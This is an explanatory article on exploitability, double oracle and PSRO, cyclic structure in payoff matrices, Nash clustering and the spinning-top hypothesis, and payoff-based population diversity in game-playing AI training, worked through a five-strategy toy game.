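# Cyclic games, population diversity and the limits of exploitability guarantees

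## Strategies, populations and exploitability

Population-based training builds game-playing programs by having each new program practise against a collection of earlier ones, whereas in plain self-play a program practises only against its latest version. Researchers have used it for two-player games such as poker, Stratego and StarCraft II. Games like these tend to contain cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), and a program that trains only against itself can go round such a cycle for a long time, learning to beat its last version while forgetting how to beat the one before. Population-based training keeps the old versions as opponents, so a program that forgets how to beat them loses to them in training.

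If the final program beats or ties with everything in the collection, that implies very little, without further assumptions, about how it will do against an opponent it has never met. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) points out that someone who had watched only rock play paper would dismiss rock as useless, and couldn't tell from those results that scissors existed. Any program that looks dominated inside a finite collection could be part of a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet. Game theory does offer one kind of strategy that is safe against opponents it has never met, and a number for how far a given program falls short of it.

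### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

A two-player game is zero-sum if whatever one player wins, the other loses. A strategy specifies what a player does, possibly with some randomness, in every situation the player could face. A strategy carried out by a trained program is usually called a policy. A whole chess engine, for example, is one strategy, and a long match between two engines can be summarized by one number, the average result. The payoff matrix is the table of average results for every strategy against every other.

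Here is the payoff matrix for a toy game with five strategies. Each entry is the row player's average payoff, and the column player gets its negative.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Strong | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Weak | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |

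Rock, paper and scissors form the usual cycle. Strong and Weak add a plain difference in skill on top of it.

A mixture picks one member of a set of strategies at random before the game and plays it throughout. A best response to an opponent is the strategy that scores highest against that opponent, out of all those the rules allow. The best response to rock is paper, which earns 1, where Strong would earn only 0.5. Against an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, those three strategies each average 0, and the best response is Strong, with 0.5. A training process searches only some of the strategies the rules allow, so it may miss the best response.

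A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each of which is a best response to the other. In a two-player zero-sum game this gives the safety property directly. Write $u_1$ for player 1's average payoff, let $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ be an equilibrium, and let $v$ be what player 1 earns in it. Since $\pi_2^*$ is player 2's best response to $\pi_1^*$, and player 2 gains exactly what player 1 loses, no other choice by player 2 can push player 1 lower:

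$$u_1(\pi_1^*, \pi_2) \;\ge\; u_1(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) = v \qquad \text{for every } \pi_2.$$

The inequality holds for every $\pi_2$, including strategies that nobody has ever played. $v$ is called the value of the game. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), notes that this value is unique even when the game has many equilibria. If both players have the same options and the same payoffs, $v$ is zero, so an equilibrium strategy at least ties on average against any opponent. In the toy game, the only equilibrium is Strong against Strong.

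The guarantee is a lower bound on the average payoff, so an equilibrium player can still lose any particular game. Nor does it ensure that the player wins as much as possible. For example, Strong wins 0.5 against an opponent who always plays rock, while paper would win 1. The argument also applies only when two players have exactly opposed interests. With three players, or with some room for cooperation, a stranger's unexpected choice can hurt an equilibrium player without helping the stranger, and the inequality fails.

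### Exploitability

In large games nobody can compute an exact equilibrium. No-limit Texas hold'em for two players has around $10^{160}$ decision points. So the practical question is how far a given pair of strategies is from one. Exploitability answers it by asking how much each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put, and averaging over the two. In the form that Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, use,

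$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1,2}\Big[\max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})\Big],$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ is the other player's strategy. The maximum runs over the full game. Exploitability is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Because the game is zero-sum, the two subtracted terms cancel, which leaves half the sum of what the two best responders earn. That is convenient, since it means one can compute exploitability without knowing the value of the game.

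In the toy game, exploitability is 1 if both players play rock, because each could gain 1 by switching to paper. It is 0.5 if both play the even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, because each could gain 0.5 by switching to Strong. It is 0 if both play Strong.

Papers differ on whether they include the factor of one half. Many report the plain sum over the two players, called NashConv, and Bighashdel and colleagues note that this sum is often called exploitability too. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) use the term this way in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) divide by the number of players in *Approximate Exploitability*. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, define exploitability as the sum but plot half of NashConv, rescaled by the largest payoff in the game. The difference is harmless if readers know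 about it, but otherwise it can make one algorithm look twice as good as another.

Match results can hide how exploitable a program is. Timbers and colleagues show this in Leduc poker, a six-card game small enough for exact best responses. They trained a program for 100,000 episodes with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method, and had it play CFR+, an algorithm that approaches an equilibrium. It lost by 0.72 a game, a plausible result for a weak but recognisable poker player. But its NashConv, a worst-case measure, was 4.78 (2.39 averaged over the players), slightly worse than the 4.74 for choosing actions uniformly at random.

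Exploitability doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because a best responder beats both every time.

### The double oracle loop and PSRO

The standard way of growing a population comes from a problem about robots. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, wanted a route for a robot that had to avoid hidden sensors, while an adversary chose where to put the sensors. The full payoff matrix, every route against every placement, was far too big to write down. But for any fixed distribution over sensor placements, finding the best route was an ordinary shortest-path problem. So they built the matrix a little at a time. Their algorithm, double oracle, starts each player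 with an arbitrary strategy and repeats four steps:

1. Fill in the payoff matrix for the strategies in the two players' current populations.
2. Solve that small game for its restricted equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which both players may use only members of their populations.
3. For each player, find a best response to the other's side of the restricted equilibrium, searching the full game.
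4. Add the best responses to the populations and return to step 1.

The loop stops when the best responses found in step 3 are already in the populations. By the definition of the restricted equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to a strategy in their population. Since the populations already contain best responses from the full game, no player can gain by switching to any other strategy either, so the restricted equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. In a finite game the loop must eventually stop, at the latest when there are no strategies left to add. McMahan and colleagues also use the two best responses from each pass to bound the value of the game from above and below. The gap between these bounds equals the NashConv of the current restricted equilibrium.

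In the toy game, if both players start with rock, the loop first adds paper, the best response to rock. The restricted equilibrium of rock and paper is paper, so the loop next adds scissors. The restricted equilibrium of all three is the even mixture, and the best response to it is Strong. No strategy does better against Strong than Strong itself, so the loop stops without adding Weak. The hope behind the method is that most strategies are bad enough for the loop to skip. On one of McMahan and colleagues' maps, with 92 sensor placements, double oracle finished in 30 rounds and 18.3 seconds, while solving the whole game directly took 8,713 seconds. The direct solver was short of memory, which exaggerates the difference.

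Double oracle can converge very slowly. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) describes a game in which both players name a number and the bigger one wins 1, or 2 if it is bigger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to name the largest number allowed. But the best response to the largest number in the population is always the next one up, so double oracle adds the numbers one at a time. With ten-digit binary numbers and a start at zero, it has to add 1,023 strategies, and the exploitability of the restricted equilibrium stays at 2 until it adds the last one. Each extra digit roughly doubles the number of strategies to add but barely lengthens the description of the game. Zhang and Sandholm also report that double oracle tends to converge fast in practice, within tens or hundreds of rounds even in enormous games.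 Still, a long run of rounds is not in itself evidence that a population is close to complete.

Poker and StarCraft II have no shortest-path algorithm to supply best responses. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which keep the double oracle loop but estimate the payoff matrix from simulated games and use reinforcement learning to approximate best responses. The algorithm trains each new policy against opponents sampled from the population, using either the restricted equilibrium, as in double oracle, or some other weighting. League training, which produced the StarCraft II program AlphaStar, is a related method.

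Part of the motivation for PSRO was that policies trained together overfit to each other. Lanctot and colleagues ran the same training several times in a laser-tag game, then swapped partners between runs. On one small map, pairs that had trained together collected an average of 30.44 points between them, while pairs from separate runs collected 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On a map where players saw less of the board, the loss was 71.7%. The game isn't zero-sum, because a tagged player loses no points, so these figures don't measure exploitability. They do show how much a policy's score can depend on playing with the partner it trained with, even when the new partner comes from the same training procedure. A parallel version of PSRO cut the two losses to 5.5% and 15.0%.

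The stopping argument no longer holds for the learned version, because reinforcement learning may miss an improvement that exists in step 3. Any exploitability figure based on an approximate best response is therefore only a lower bound, as Bighashdel and colleagues stress.

### The policy hull and population exploitability

Exploitability as defined so far applies to a particular pair of strategies. A population is instead judged by the best its members can do when mixed. The set of all mixtures they can form is called the policy hull. Population exploitability, which Yao and colleagues introduced as a measure for PSRO, is the exploitability of the least exploitable pair of mixtures, one from each player's hull. Equivalently, it can be computed by solving the game twice, each time restricting a different player to their population and leaving the other unrestricted, then averaging what the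 two unrestricted players win.

Yao and colleagues prove that population exploitability is zero if and only if the hull contains an equilibrium of the full game, and that enlarging the hull can never increase it. Since the loop only ever adds strategies, population exploitability never rises from one round to the next. The exploitability of the restricted equilibrium has no such guarantee, and in the toy game the two numbers come apart after a single round:

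| Population | Restricted equilibrium | Its exploitability | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | 1 | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Paper | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | A third of each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rock, paper, scissors, Strong | Strong | 0 | 0 |

If the population contains only rock and paper, the restricted equilibrium is to always play paper, because neither strategy beats it. In the full game, scissors beats paper and earns a payoff of 1. Playing rock and paper with equal probability does worse within the population, since paper beats rock, but no opponent in the full game can earn more than 0.5 on average against it.

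McAleer and colleagues built a three-strategy game in which adding a strategy makes the restricted equilibrium more exploitable. With one strategy in each population, its exploitability is 1 per player (they report the sum, 2). After double oracle adds a second strategy, exploitability per player rises to 2, because the restricted equilibrium puts all its weight on the new strategy, which loses heavily to the third. Playing the old strategy two-thirds of the time and the new one a third of the time would reduce it to 2/3. A training run that stops early can therefore return a worse mixture than the one it started with, even though a better mixture of the same policies was available.

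The population in the third row of the table consists of rock, paper and scissors. Their even mixture ties with each of them, so exploitability computed over these three strategies alone is 0. In the full game, Strong beats each of the three by 0.5, so every mixture of them has an exploitability of at least 0.5. The even mixture achieves this minimum because none of the other four strategies gains anything against it. The population exploitability is therefore 0.5, all of it due to a strategy the population lacks. Wang and colleagues call this part of exploitability the discovery gap. Adding Strong to the population would remove the gap, while adding Weak would leave it at 0.5.

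## Cycles in real games and how they are measured

The cycle and the difference in skill are easy to tell apart in the five-strategy game because it consists of only those two parts. A payoff matrix from a real game has no labels to separate them. The more cyclic a game is, the less results within a population can prove about other matchups. If a game had no cycles, a program that beat the strongest member of its population would also beat everyone that member beats, including opponents the program had never met.

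### Ratings and the cyclic remainder

Suppose $m$ strategies have all played each other, and $A_{ij}$ is the average payoff of strategy $i$ against strategy $j$. Give each strategy a rating equal to the average of its row, and subtract the differences in ratings from the matrix:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} A_{ij}, \qquad A_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + C_{ij}.$$

The differences $r_i - r_j$ are the rating part of the matrix. Whatever they fail to account for, $C_{ij}$, is the cyclic remainder.

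In the five-strategy game, the ratings are 0 for rock, paper and scissors, 0.5 for Strong and −0.5 for Weak. Strong earns 0.5 against rock, which is exactly the difference in their ratings, so the remainder is zero. The same is true of every other entry involving Strong or Weak. Rock, paper and scissors have equal ratings, so the remainder among them is the entire original cycle.

The remainder also has a direct formula, which Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) give in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*:

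$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k}\big(A_{ij} + A_{jk} + A_{ki}\big).$$

Each term adds up the payoffs around a triangle, from $i$ to $j$ to $k$ and back to $i$. If every payoff were just a difference in ratings, every triangle would sum to zero. For rock against paper, the triangle through scissors gives −3, the triangles through Strong and Weak give −1 each, and the two degenerate triangles through rock and paper give 0. The average is −1, as expected. Each row of the remainder averages zero, so a strategy's wins against some opponents balance its losses to others. This is how Balduzzi and colleagues define a cyclic game. The two parts are also orthogonal, so their sums of squared entries add up to the game's total. In the example that total is 11, with 5 from the ratings and 6 from the cycle.

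This split is easy to over-interpret because the ratings depend on which strategies are in the matrix. Adding a second copy of scissors to plain rock paper scissors raises rock's rating from 0 to 0.25 and lowers paper's from 0 to −0.25, although the game itself is unchanged. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the split also exists for infinite families of strategies, but only after choosing how much weight each strategy gets in the average. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) illustrates the problem with a biased variant of rock paper scissors, in which equal weights rank rock above paper and paper above scissors. Rock ranks first because it is very good at beating scissors. But if scissors is vulnerable, fewer opponents will choose it, and beating it should count for less. At the game's mixed equilibrium, players choose rock about 36% of the time, paper 41% and scissors 22%. *Deviation Ratings* proposes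 a rating that does not change when copies of a strategy are added.

A cyclic remainder also doesn't imply that the players beat each other in a cycle. Suppose three players have a strict order, and the better one always wins by exactly 1. Their ratings are 2/3, 0 and −2/3, so the first player's predicted margin over the third is 4/3. The actual margin is 1, so the split leaves a cyclic remainder of size 1/3 even though the ranking predicts every winner correctly.

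The remainder also depends on the scale used. Suppose the first player beats the second 75% of the time, the second beats the third 75% of the time, and the first beats the third 90% of the time. The margins over an even score are 25, 25 and 40 percentage points. The first two add up to 50 rather than 40, which leaves a remainder of 10. The ratios of wins to losses are 3, 3 and 9, and the logarithms of the first two add up exactly to the logarithm of the third, so there is no remainder on this scale, called log-odds.

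### What a single rating misses

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, works in log-odds. It gives each player one number and predicts

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(r_i - r_j)/400}}.$$

A prediction of this form can only represent the rating part of a game. In rock paper scissors, all three moves have the same rating, so Elo predicts an even chance in every match between different moves, when the true chances are 0 and 100%.

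Hamilton and colleagues prove that, if the log-odds contain any cyclic remainder, the final Elo ratings depend on who plays whom. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. If all pairs meet equally often, the three end up with the same rating. If A and C never meet, A ends up 191 points above B, and B 191 points above C. Elo then predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, although C would win 75% of their games. Leaving out a different pair would put a different player on top. For any fixed pattern of matches that connects all the players, the final ratings exist and are unique, so stable ratings do not show that the game is free of cycles.

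Elo can misrank players even without a cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a case in which player A narrowly beats both B and C, while B beats C by a wide margin. Suppose A wins 55% of games against each opponent and B wins 95% against C. In a round robin, A averages 1.10 wins and B averages 1.40, because B beats C more often than A does. Elo therefore rates B above A and wrongly predicts that B is the favorite when they play each other.

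The same thing can happen with other solo measures of strength. *Optimal Play, Nontransitivity, and Nash Equilibria in Dice Bingo* (2026) compares boards in a game where players race to complete their boards from dice rolls. In one pair of boards, A and B, B looks more likely to finish first if each board gets its own dice, but A is more likely to win if both players use the same rolls. Some boards form a true cycle in these head-to-head races when each player uses the strategy that is best for solo play.

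### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues use a simple geometric game as their model of pure cyclicity. In the disc game, each strategy is a point on a disc, and the payoff of $v = (v_1, v_2)$ against $w = (w_1, w_2)$ is

$$\phi(v, w) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1.$$

This equals the product of the two points' distances from the centre, times the sine of the angle from $v$ to $w$. A point therefore beats everything less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to everything less than half a turn clockwise. Three points a third of a turn apart form a game of rock paper scissors. If the strategies cover the disc evenly, each averages zero, so the ratings contain no information. Self-play can go clockwise around the disc forever.

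Whether the disc game looks transitive also depends on which strategies are sampled. Among points on the rim at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the first beats the other two and the second beats the third, so the ranking is consistent. A point added at 240 degrees creates a cycle, because it loses to the point at 120 and beats the one at 0, which had ranked first. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, apart from borderline cases, a set of players in a disc game is fully cyclic if the polygon around their points contains the centre and fully transitive if it does not. Someone who sampled strategies from only one side of the disc would therefore conclude that the whole game was transitive.

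Bertrand and colleagues use this to measure whether a game is transitive or cyclic. The log-odds of any payoff matrix can be written as a sum of disc games, and they prove that at most one of these is transitive. One can therefore fit the largest disc game to a set of results and check whether it is transitive or cyclic. If it is transitive, each player gets two numbers, a strength and a consistency, where a consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and reliably loses to stronger ones. The second number helps a great deal when the game is cyclic. They simulated a disc game, hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. Elo's mean squared error was 0.079, a typical miss of 28 percentage points, while the disc fit was almost exact. But in an even blend of an Elo game and a disc game, one disc did barely better than Elo, and they needed two to predict the results well.

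### Nash clusters

A different approach replaces the row average with an equilibrium. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, introduce Nash clustering, which works as follows:

1. Find a Nash equilibrium of the payoff matrix.
2. Put every strategy that the equilibrium plays with positive probability into a cluster.
3. Remove those strategies and repeat with the rest until none remain.

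In the five-strategy game, the equilibrium is Strong alone, so the first cluster has one member. With Strong removed, the equilibrium is the even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, which form the second cluster. Weak forms the last cluster alone. The order of the clusters measures skill, and their sizes, 1, 3 and 1, measure how cyclic the game is at each level.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that an earlier cluster at least ties with a later one if each side plays its best mixture. Individual members of the earlier cluster can still lose to strategies in the later one. Suppose we add blunt scissors to rock paper scissors. The new strategy beats paper by 0.5 but loses to rock by 1 and to proper scissors by 0.5. It averages −1/3 against the even mixture of the original three, so it falls into the second cluster, even though it beats paper, which is in the first.

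A large cluster doesn't have to contain a cycle. When a matrix has several equilibria, Czarnecki and colleagues choose the one that spreads its probability most evenly, because it is unique, which makes the result reproducible. If twenty unbeatable players always draw with each other, this choice puts all twenty into the first cluster, although one would have been enough. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may make the top of the skill range look wider than necessary.

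For this reason they also count cycles directly, by marking which strategies beat which and counting the three-way cycles that pass through each strategy. In the example, rock, paper and scissors each lie on one such cycle, and Strong and Weak lie on none. They count only three-way cycles because no fast general method is known for finding the longest cycle.

### The spinning top hypothesis

Czarnecki and colleagues designed these measures to test a claim about the games people like to play. They argue that such a game must reward practice, so that experienced players generally beat beginners, and must offer several styles of play that do well against some opponents and badly against others. They expect style to matter less as players get stronger. They also expect few strategies to lose to almost everything, because losing reliably takes some skill too. If height represents skill and width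 represents the amount of cyclicity at that level, the game is shaped like a spinning top, narrow at both ends and wide in the middle.

A theorem covers the wide middle. A game is $n$-bit communicative if each player can send the other $n$ bits of information through their moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. For any table of wins and losses among $\lfloor 2^n \rfloor$ players, where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ means rounding down, such a game contains $\lfloor 2^n \rfloor$ deterministic strategies that produce exactly that table when they play each other.

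The proof constructs the strategies. Each one has an identity number and a copy of the table. It uses its opening moves to signal its number in a shared code, and it decodes its opponent's number from the opponent's moves. Both then look up which of them is supposed to win. Since either can still win at this point, they play an agreed sequence of moves that leads to the right result, with the designated loser losing deliberately. If the table has strategy 2 beating strategy 1, strategy 3 beating strategy 2, and so on until strategy 1 beats the last, the strategies form one very long cycle.

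Tic-tac-toe is 5.58-bit communicative. Since $2^{5.58}$ is a little under 48, its strategies can realize every possible 47-by-47 table of results. The construction for Go divides the board into two halves of 180 points, with the centre point left empty. Each player fills their own half, and the order of their moves encodes a message. There are 180! possible orders, enough for at least 1,000 bits. After 360 moves the board looks the same whatever the messages were, and Black resigns or plays on the centre point, depending on the table. So Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Ten-minute matches of StarCraft or Dota allow at least 36,000 bits, counting one bit for each of sixty actions a second.

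These numbers are lower bounds, and sometimes very loose ones. Rock paper scissors is a cycle, but it is 0-bit communicative because a player's only move settles the result. A small game built for the paper has only 161 deterministic strategies, so that all of them could be examined without sampling. It is 2-bit communicative, which guarantees 4-by-4 tables, but its largest Nash clusters contain 40 strategies.

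The strategies in the proof aren't designed to win. Czarnecki and colleagues say that they would be very weak, though better than strategies designed to lose, and that a human player is unlikely to use them. The theorem therefore shows that the full space of strategies contains extremely long cycles, but not whether players who are all trying to win will encounter any. It also doesn't prove that the spinning top is narrow at its ends. Czarnecki and colleagues repeated the tic-tac-toe calculation for players that search a given number of moves ahead, and found that the guaranteed cycle length falls quickly as the search gets deeper. This suggests that the cycles themselves may get shorter, because a player with only one good move can't use its choice of moves to send messages, but a falling lower bound doesn't prove that they do.

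### The evidence from programs

The case for the narrow ends therefore depends on measurement. Czarnecki and colleagues studied nine games: Hex on a three-by-three board, Go and Quoridor on both three-by-three and four-by-four boards, tic-tac-toe, a reversed tic-tac-toe in which making a line loses, Connect Four, and StarCraft II. They did not include chess or full-sized Go.

Even tic-tac-toe has around $10^{567}$ deterministic strategies, so "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" used a sample. For each of the eight board games, it generated 2,000 agents from standard search algorithms, 900 of which tried to lose. Agents searched to different depths to produce different levels of skill, and otherwise identical agents had different random seeds to produce different behaviour at the same level. Each pair played twice, with each agent going first once. Removing agents with identical results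 left about 1,000 per game on average. In all nine games, the Nash clusters were largest in the middle of the skill range and smaller at both ends. On the three-by-three Go board, even the strongest level had clusters with more than one member.

The sampling method helps to produce this shape because it generates less variety among strong players. One of the main types of agent searches a fixed number of moves ahead and picks a random move if the search does not reach the end of the game. The seed affects its play only when it picks a random move, so agents that search deeper behave more alike. In tic-tac-toe, which lasts at most nine moves, a nine-move search always reaches the end, so all fifty seeds give the same player and removing duplicates leaves only one. The method could easily miss two strong players with quite different styles.

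The StarCraft II data have a different problem. They come from the 900 agents in AlphaStar's training league, where new agents were trained to beat earlier ones. None of them tried to lose, so by Czarnecki and colleagues' own reasoning the bottom of the spinning top should be missing. It appears anyway, because every later agent had trained to beat the earliest agents, which never had a chance to respond. Czarnecki and colleagues say that this result describes AlphaStar's league and not necessarily StarCraft II.

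The spinning-top shape can appear even without a game. The authors filled a matrix with random numbers, giving each strategy a skill drawn from a bell curve and adding independent noise to every pairing. The clusters were again widest in the middle, because most of the strategies were there and the noise had more chances to create cycles. They offer this as a simple model of a game of skill. The shape alone therefore can't distinguish a game with many styles at medium skill from a sample with many members at medium skill.

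Arithmetic also biases counts of three-way cycles toward strategies with middling win rates. A strategy that beats $w$ others and loses to $l$ others can be on at most $w \times l$ three-way cycles, because each cycle includes one opponent it beats and one it loses to. Among 101 strategies, one with 50 wins and 50 losses can be on up to 2,500 cycles, while one with 95 wins and 5 losses can be on at most 475. A plot of cycles against win rate must therefore fall to zero at win rates of 0% and 100%, whatever the game.

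The measures can still find other shapes. In Blotto, two players secretly divide units among several fields, and whoever sends more units to a field wins it. With 10 units and 5 fields there are about 1,000 ways to do this, and Czarnecki and colleagues found that the clusters kept growing with skill. The fields are interchangeable, so any good division is just as good with the fields swapped, and a player who doesn't randomize over these versions is predictable. Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, resembled Blotto. The disc game has essentially no skill axis.

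Czarnecki and colleagues point out that researchers invented several of these games to study game theory, and that people don't play them for fun. That explanation fits Kuhn poker less well, because it is a simplified version of a game many people play. Kuhn poker and Blotto both involve hidden information. When players cannot see each other's cards or choices, the best strategy usually has to be unpredictable, so the equilibrium mixes several deterministic strategies and the first cluster has several members. In chess or Go, where players take turns and can see everything, there is always a deterministic strategy that at least ties with every opponent when both play each colour once, so the tip of the top can be a single strategy. This gives some reason to expect a narrow top in board games, but the reasoning doesn't apply to poker or to StarCraft II, where players see only part of the map.

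### Human games of chess and Xiangqi

Search algorithms with random seeds may not resemble human players. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021), Sanjaya, Wang and Yang therefore looked for the spinning top in human chess. They collected over a billion games from the online servers Lichess and FICS, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games from each month.

Individual players have not played each other often enough, across the whole range of skill, to fill in a payoff matrix, so Sanjaya and colleagues treated ranges of Elo ratings as strategies. The payoff of one range against another is the average result of games between their players, with the two colours weighted equally. Where the sample had no games for a pairing, they used the result predicted by the Elo formula. In every year from 2013 to 2020, and on both servers, cluster sizes and three-way cycles peaked at ratings between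 about 1300 and 1700.

This method measures rating ranges rather than strategies, and each range averages over thousands of people with all kinds of styles. If aggressive players beat defensive ones at the same rating, defensive players beat a third style, and that style beats aggressive players, the average hides the cycle. The method can also show cycles that don't exist. Elo predicts a score of about 51.4% for the higher of two ranges 10 points apart, and it takes around 1,200 games before that edge is as large as one standard error. With fewer games, chance will often decide which range "beats" the other. When Czarnecki and colleagues added noise to a pure Elo game, which has no cycles, it produced large Nash clusters.

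At the ends of the skill range, players are few, and very strong and very weak players rarely meet, so more of their results come from the Elo formula, which by definition produces no cycles. In the middle of the range, noisy results from real games fill the matrix. Even if chess were equally cyclic at every level, this procedure would tend to make it look more cyclic where there are more games.

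The peak coincides with the ratings where most players are. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles hold people back there, because a player at that level has to learn to handle many different styles. They cite chess forum threads as evidence that players get stuck at these ratings. Their explanation may be true, but having more data at those ratings would produce the same coincidence.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, in *JiangJun*. They used just over 10,000 games from the website PlayOK, again with rating ranges as strategies and Elo predictions in the empty cells. They too found the largest clusters at medium ratings, and the most three-way cycles among ranges that won between 40% and 60% of the time, which is where the arithmetic bias would produce them. The sample is also very small for this purpose. Even 30 rating ranges would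 make 435 pairings, with about 23 games each if they were spread evenly, and a standard error of about ten percentage points in each win rate. I would expect a fair number of cycles in such a matrix even if Xiangqi had none.

### Near the top of the skill range

Trained programs are usually much stronger than the average player, so the upper part of the spinning top matters most for them. Bertrand and colleagues studied this part using individual players rather than rating ranges. They took 4.7 million Lichess games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. To reduce noise, they kept only pairs that had met many times, and they fitted a single disc game to the results. The fit had a strong transitive component at thresholds of 60 and 70 games per pair, and was fully transitive once they required more than 80.

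That is better evidence for a narrow top than the studies with rating ranges provide, and it suggests that some of the apparent cyclicity in chess data is noise. But a stricter requirement leaves fewer pairs, and a three-way cycle can only show up if all three pairs have played enough. Players also choose their opponents, and people who play each other 80 times may not be typical. The test covers only the largest component, so it could miss a smaller cyclic one.

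Bertrand and colleagues analysed 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games, and the results looked less transitive than those for chess, even with more than 200 games per pair of players. They still describe both games as transitive on the whole. Their data combine the three races a StarCraft player can choose, which would partly hide any cycle between races.

There is less data on strong programs. Li and colleagues report a cycle between three successive versions of a Xiangqi program that, like DeepMind's AlphaZero, learned by self-play. The first beat the second with probability 0.62, the second beat the third with probability 0.54, and the third apparently beat the first with probability 0.63 (the text names the wrong winner for this match, but no other reading is consistent). Each pair played at least 100 games. With 100 games the standard error is about 0.05, so the second and third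 versions could easily be evenly matched, in which case there is no cycle. The other two results are more solid, and they show that the third version did better against the first than its record against the second would suggest, so a single rating per program would not have predicted all three matches.

All of these samples consist of players who reached their level by beating ordinary opponents. A strategy that beats the best players but loses to mediocre ones would have a mediocre rating, and few strong players would ever meet it. It would be absent from a matrix of elite players, and a matrix of rating ranges would average its results with those of other players. Such strategies exist in at least one game, Go, where researchers have trained an attacker that beats a top program but loses to human amateurs, whom the program beats easily.

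## Diversity measured by payoffs

A payoff matrix can include only strategies that have already been found. Since 2019 several groups have tried to widen the search by rewarding new members of a population for being different from the old ones. Some scores for difference compare behaviour, meaning the actions that policies take and the situations they reach. The scores in this section compare only results, so two policies count as different if they do well and badly against different opponents. If a StarCraft II program sends a unit in a pointless circle and then plays as usual, it behaves differently but gets the same payoffs.

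### The gamescape

Balduzzi and colleagues work with the rows of the payoff matrix. Write $m_j$ for the row of strategy $j$, which lists its average payoffs against a fixed set of opponents. A mixture earns the corresponding weighted average of its members' rows, so the set

$$\mathcal{G} = \Big\{\sum_j \alpha_j m_j \;:\; \alpha_j \ge 0,\; \sum_j \alpha_j = 1\Big\}$$

contains every combination of results that the population can achieve against those opponents. They call it the gamescape. The policy hull contains the mixtures themselves, while the gamescape contains only their results, and two different mixtures can have the same results.

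For rock, paper and scissors playing each other, the rows are (0, −1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 1, 0), and the gamescape is the triangle with these corners. Its centre, (0, 0, 0), gives the payoffs of the even mixture. Balduzzi and colleagues show that adding a second copy of scissors changes the ratings of rock and paper but not the shape of the gamescape. If the strategies differ only in skill, the gamescape is a line. The gamescape of a cycle of $n$ strategies has $n-1$ dimensions if $n$ is odd and $n-2$ if it is even.

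A game with cycles may have no best strategy, so Balduzzi and colleagues propose training to enlarge the gamescape instead. They prove that a population whose mixtures include all of another's does at least as well as the other against any set of opponents. This result is about mixtures, and it doesn't imply that a larger set of payoff rows is also better.

### Effective diversity and the rectified Nash response

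A gamescape can also grow because a new strategy loses in a new way. To exclude such strategies, Balduzzi and colleagues define effective diversity using only the strategies that the population's Nash equilibrium plays:

$$d = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j \max(A_{ij}, 0),$$

where $p_i$ is the equilibrium probability of strategy $i$. In words, draw two strategies independently from the equilibrium and average the first one's winning margin, counting a loss as zero. For rock, paper and scissors, three of the nine possible draws are wins by 1, so effective diversity is 1/3. In a five-move version where each move beats two others, it is 0.4. If no margin exceeds 1, it always stays below 1/2.

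This score is not meant to measure distance from an equilibrium. In the disc game, the equilibrium is the centre of the disc, and any three strategies that form a triangle around the centre can reproduce it by mixing. No strategy beats the centre, so PSRO then has no winning response to add. But strategies near the rim win by larger margins, so a large triangle is better than a small one at exploiting an opponent who always plays the same strategy. Doubling each strategy's distance from the centre quadruples the triangle's effective diversity, while its population exploitability stays at 0.

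The rectified Nash response is a version of PSRO that tries to raise effective diversity. Each round has four steps:

1. Find the Nash equilibrium of the population's payoff matrix.
2. For each strategy that the equilibrium plays, select the equilibrium strategies that it beats or ties with.
3. Starting from a copy of that strategy, train a new one against the selected opponents, weighted by their equilibrium probabilities.
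4. Add all the new strategies to the population.

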